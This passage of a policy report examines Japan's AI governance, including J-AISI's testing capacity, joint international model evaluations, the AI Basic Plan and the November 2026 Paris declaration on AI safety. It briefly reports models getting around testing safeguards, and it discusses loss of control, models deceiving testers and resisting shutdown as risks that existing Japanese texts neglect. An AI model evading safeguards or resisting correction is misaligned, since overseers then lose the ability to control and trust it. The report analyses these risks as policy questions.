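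Britain's institute has much closer access to AI models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes tests of OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The two models in the title broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. In April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, on a small, weakly defended company network.

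It is unclear whether Japanese agencies relied on the British evaluation of Mythos. They would have had good reason to, since the Cabinet Office had concluded that same month that J-AISI could not yet test models itself. But J-AISI's July overview does not mention the evaluation, and the banks' efforts to obtain Mythos suggest that they wanted to use it to examine their own systems rather than depend on a published result.

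### The international network and its joint tests

Cooperation with foreign institutes could make up for some of what J-AISI lacks. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, at the invitation of the United States. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members divided the work into three tracks: the risks of AI-generated content, joint testing of models, and risk assessment for advanced AI.

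The Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the joint-testing track. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes a more modest role, saying that Japan and Singapore co-chaired the discussion of how to evaluate models in several languages. J-AISI's account is probably more accurate, because Singapore's institute hosts the full reports on the second and third tests.

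In a joint test, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their findings. If the findings differ, the institutes can check whether their methods explain why. The second joint test, which J-AISI first reported on in February 2025, covered evaluation in different languages. This is a sensible speciality for Japan, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Japanese. The test was meant to improve the methods more than to rank the models. The network published the detailed reports on the second and third tests at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025.

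J-AISI depended on its domestic partners here too. The National Institute of Informatics built datasets to make the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate, and J-AISI supplied them to other countries in its own name.

In November 2025, Britain took over from the United States as the group's coordinator. At a meeting in San Diego the next month, the members agreed to rename the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". They issued a joint paper on AI evaluation at their meeting in India in February 2026. They agreed, among other things, that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, but how to evaluate AI in actual use was still an open problem.

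The two largest contributors had already changed their priorities. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 and gave more attention to crime, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The American institute became CAISI that June and shifted its focus towards national security and competitiveness, including the study of foreign AI systems.

In July 2026, the UK AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Among other things, they measured its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which is close to what J-AISI tested in GLM-5.3 three months later. When a model's weights are public, several institutes can do this kind of work separately and compare results.

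Closed models are harder to test because the network cannot compel a developer to hand one over, and Britain's access to OpenAI's systems without safeguards does not automatically extend to Japan. As the British tests move further into security, their details may also become too sensitive to share widely. The April slides include plans to use Japan's security-clearance system to protect the information J-AISI handles.

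J-AISI noted in its annual report that some members were seeking bilateral technical partnerships, and it has since tried one with South Korea's AI safety institute. The two held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. The Japanese presented JAI-Trust and their work on healthcare and robotics. The Koreans presented their model evaluations and their red teaming of systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The worked example in Japan's own guide does not cover such systems.

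The two institutes also discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, since both need tests in languages other than English. The workshop was meant to lay a basis for regular exchange. But as 春夏冬 points out, J-AISI's announcement mentions no signed agreement and no plan for joint work.

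## Does Japan put catching up ahead of limiting frontier risk?

The Japanese government denies that it has to choose between catching up and limiting frontier risk. The first principle of its second AI Basic Plan is "promoting innovation while mitigating risks", and Prime Minister Takaichi took the same position at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. She called AI an engine of global growth and stressed the need to address its risks and build a "trustworthy" framework, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

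The ruling LDP set out its own view that April in a white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026). The party thinks the country as a whole should focus on earning trust in AI, through a combination of law, technical testing and better-informed users, rather than on debating whether regulation should be strict or loose. It also thinks a country that earns this trust would gain an advantage in foreign markets.

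In the same paper, the party criticizes the law that the Diet had passed less than a year earlier. It concedes that existing law is not enough on its own and wants Japan to stop waiting for a serious accident before legislating. It also asks for stronger enforcement of Article 16, the act's provision on investigating AI harms, and for more capacity at J-AISI to test and audit models.

Still, only two of the 17 chapters in the paper's summary edition deal mainly with risk or international rules. Most of the others cover robots, chips, electricity and the use of AI in particular fields. The party's list of hearings leans the same way. Its AI subcommittee heard from ministries, academics and many companies, including Anthropic, Google and Palantir. It also heard from J-AISI's director and groups worried about cloned voices, but the list includes no bar association or consumer organisation.

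Companies disagreed about regulation at the working group's hearings in autumn 2026. Google opposed duties that apply before release, while Anthropic's Japanese arm asked for binding rules on frontier developers.

Some of the pressure for tougher rules has little to do with frontier risk. Alongside the AI Promotion Act, both chambers of the Diet adopted a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes and other harmful uses (Kosterit, 2025, *Japan's AI Promotion Act*). Kosterit, a doctoral student at Purdue University, attributes the act's focus on innovation partly to the government's growing fear of falling behind.

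A law on frontier risk can concentrate on a handful of developers, unlike a law against deepfakes, which has to cover services that millions of people use. Japan could therefore be strict about frontier risk and relaxed about most other AI.

### Few frontier developers, many users

Japan builds few of the world's most capable models, so one defence of light rules is that strict ones would mostly burden Japanese companies that use foreign AI and cannot control how its developers train it.

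This is a good objection to a badly designed law, but the working group's outline of 18 November 2026 largely avoids the problem because its duties fall mainly on providers of highly capable AI, including foreign ones.

Whether foreign developers would obey is harder to predict. Japan is a large and rich market, so developers that want to sell there have a reason to accept its conditions. Ichikawa thinks Japan lacks the market power to set global standards, but it needs less power to obtain incident reports and safety information. Developers that already prepare such material for the European Union could meet a similar Japanese request with little extra work, and would be unlikely to leave the country over it.

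Japan's need for foreign AI models weakens its bargaining position with their developers. The government can hardly threaten to shut out Anthropic while it is trying to get Claude Mythos for Japanese banks. Japan also relies almost entirely on foreign products for high-performance AI in cyber defence, according to Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed in the United States*. In a survey by MM Research Institute, 67% of corporate cyber defence staff worried that their data could leak abroad or that foreign governments could suddenly restrict use of the models.

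Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at Daiichi Life Research Institute, suggests preparing for these risks by using open-source models, among other measures. Using such models would reduce the dependence, but J-AISI's test of GLM-5.3 shows that freely available models can also help attackers.

The size of its market therefore gives Japan enough leverage to ask developers for information, and perhaps for precautions they already take elsewhere, but probably not enough to impose burdensome demands that no other country makes. The reported maximum fine of 100 million yen would hardly matter to a leading developer, so compliance would depend largely on whether the company values its standing with the Japanese government.

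### What holds users back

Japan had no AI law in 2023, yet fewer than one in ten people there had used generative AI. Light rules were not enough to get people to use AI, which suggests that regulation was not the main obstacle. Regulation could still slow adoption further.

The communications ministry's survey points to more ordinary obstacles, such as seeing no need for AI or not knowing how to use it. For small companies, the LDP's white paper lists managers who do not understand AI, a shortage of staff who could lead projects, and a lack of money. Companies can get subsidies for computer systems but find them hard to use for AI because the schemes' purpose is unclear. The party proposes training, practical advice and better subsidies. It wants faster adoption, so it had good reason to blame regulation if it thought regulation was hurting small companies.

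In some fields the party complains of too few rules. It says Japan has neither adequate safety standards for AI-controlled robots nor a clear division of responsibility when something goes wrong. It also wants the law updated to cover AI agents that make payments or investments, and it calls for an agreed way to test the safety of self-driving systems. Investors in these fields may well prefer demanding rules to unclear ones. In the chapter on government, however, the party regards current laws and administrative procedures as an obstacle.

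None of this shows what effect duties on frontier developers would have. A developer might release a model later in Japan, or not at all, and Japanese users would then be worse off because of a rule that does not apply to them directly. Google's opposition to duties before release suggests that this could happen. But developers' own caution has already caused the kind of delay that opponents of regulation fear. In 2026, Japanese banks had to negotiate for access to the newest cyber models, even though no Japanese law restricted it.

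### Guidance without fines

Ichikawa's claim that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance has some support. Two foreign companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed agreements with J-AISI though no law required them to. TikTok Japan's head of public policy also appeared before the LDP's subcommittee in spring 2026 to report on Seedance 2.0, a video generator made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

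These examples show that companies will talk to the government. They are weaker evidence that companies will change a product or hand over information that could embarrass them. X did not respond promptly over Grok, and some companies refused to cooperate under Article 16, which suggests that some will not.

Even one company's refusal to follow guidance could matter for frontier risk, because very few companies build the most capable models and the one that refuses could cause the harm. Nearly all of these companies are foreign, so the habits of Japanese business are a poor guide to how they will behave. In most other areas of policy, a few refusals would matter little. For example, if 95% of companies followed guidance on labelling AI-generated pictures, the public would be much better informed.

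The government left out penalties partly because it was confident of voluntary compliance. Some experts think it also wanted to avoid discouraging investment, Kosterit reports. The LDP's request for stronger enforcement suggests that by April 2026 even the ruling party doubted that the arrangement would be enough.

### How quickly can Japan tighten its rules?

Supporters of a flexible law can point to how quickly the government revised the AI Basic Plan. It published a draft on 19 June 2026, less than six months after adopting the first plan. Jiji Press reported that the government would ask for public comments before seeking cabinet approval. The new plan followed on 14 July, 25 days after the draft.

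But the plan is a cabinet document, so the cabinet can change it without the Diet's approval. Binding duties require an act of the Diet, and Japan has moved more slowly on those. The LDP asked for changes to the law in April, the July plan provided only for a continuing review, and the working group first met on 28 October. The main points of a bill appeared a month later.

The AI Promotion Act's timeline gives a rough idea of how long the rest might take. The Diet passed it five months after the expert panel adopted its draft report, and the Act took full effect about three months later. At the same pace, the Diet would pass the new bill around the end of April 2027, a year after the white paper and more than three years after lawyers working with the LDP published their draft with penalties.

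A law that takes a year to amend can easily be one or two generations of models behind. In the British institute's tests, AI models went from a first successful attack on a weakly defended network in April 2026 to reliably breaking into the hardest network by December.

The six-month revision shows that Japan can change its priorities quickly, which is useful, but not that it can impose new obligations quickly. The new bill could narrow the gap between the two speeds if it let the cabinet update the definition of a highly capable model without returning to the Diet. The Diet would then have to decide only once that such models need binding rules.

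### The risks in the AI Basic Plan

The second AI Basic Plan gives far more attention to cyberattacks than to loss of control. Its governance section lists ten measures for managing AI risks at home. Three deal with cyberattacks and other crime, and include a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. Two concern citizens' rights or help for people harmed by AI, one concerns false information, and one concerns young users. The remaining three commit the government to reviewing its rules, gathering information and strengthening J-AISI.

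None of the ten measures mentions loss of control. The measure on J-AISI comes closest because it includes the ability to evaluate guardrails and other technical controls on AI models. The plan also calls for developers to build control functions into the design of AI.

A footnote on human responsibility in the Cabinet Office's plan describes three ways for people to work with AI: taking part in each task, supervising a process that AI carries out, or keeping the initiative and using AI as a tool. All three assume that the AI accepts human direction, so they help a manager decide how much to delegate but don't address a system that resists correction. The plan also mentions "AI creating AI" as an advance in AI's abilities but does not list it among the risks.

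There is a reasonable case for this order of priorities. Criminals and states already use AI in cyberattacks, and Japan can start defending against them now by finding weaknesses in its own systems. The same work offers some protection against an AI system that acts on its own, because a well-defended network is harder for any intruder to enter. But it does not show whether a model would deceive its testers or avoid being shut down, which requires separate tests.

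Other governments have treated frontier risk as more urgent. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to capable AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

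### Takaichi at the Paris meeting

Speaking online to a meeting that the French government hosted on 9 November 2026, Takaichi described cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges from the most advanced AI. She called international cooperation essential, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), and wanted deeper international discussion of how to promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time.

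She went further than she had at the G7 summit in June. According to the foreign ministry's summary, she spoke there of serious risks from frontier AI, but her examples were the cybersecurity of finance, telecommunications and electricity, and the safety of children.

Reports conflict on whether Japan signed the meeting's closing declaration. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan did not sign. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists Japan among nine countries that signed on 9 November.

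The confusion probably comes from an earlier list of six countries in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). That list omits Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, but the statement remained open to new endorsements, according to a note beside it. The Dutch list is later and fuller, so Japan very probably did sign. The Japanese developer Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian list, and neither government explains why.

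The signatories promised to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for dangerous misuse and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Governments and companies also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use.

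For Japan, the most important promise may be "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, which should make it harder for them to object in principle to Japanese standards. But Japan had no binding standards for frontier models when it signed. Two days later, its officials proposed some narrow rules to the working group.

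*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak. The declaration sets no common level of risk at which a developer would have to stop.

The table compares it with the main Japanese texts and with the Hiroshima code, which Japan led the G7 in writing.

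| Text | Cyberattacks | False information | Rights and privacy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Yes | Labels for AI-generated content | Yes | Models that copy themselves or train others |
| AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Only as part of crime in general | No | Yes | No |
| LDP white paper (summary edition), April 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Only as malfunction |
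| Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Yes | Only as chains of malfunctions |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes, by name |
| Working group's outline, 18 November 2026 | Yes | Left to existing rules | Left to existing rules | Unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption |

Japan has accepted stronger language about control in international texts than in its own. It helped write a 2023 code under which developers should check whether models can copy themselves, but the law it passed two years later does not mention the subject. The most likely reason is that the code was for developers of the most advanced AI, most of them abroad, while the law was meant to get Japanese people and companies to use AI. The outline of 18 November is the first of these domestic texts to come closer to the international language on control.

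### The planned AI summit

Japan also wants to host one of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Takaichi announced this in February 2026 in a video message to the fourth summit, in Delhi (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The LDP's white paper proposes hosting it in fiscal 2028, which begins in April 2028. The government has said only that it wants to host one soon, and Takaichi repeated this at the November meeting.

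Japan's plans for the summit so far have more to do with spreading AI than with controlling it. The second AI Basic Plan lists the summit under cooperation with South-East Asia and other developing regions, and gives its purpose as building "trustworthy AI ecosystems" with other countries. In November Takaichi linked the summit to her policy of a free and open Indo-Pacific. As host, Japan would have considerable influence over the agenda, and could use it to give loss of control more attention than the AI Basic Plan has so far.
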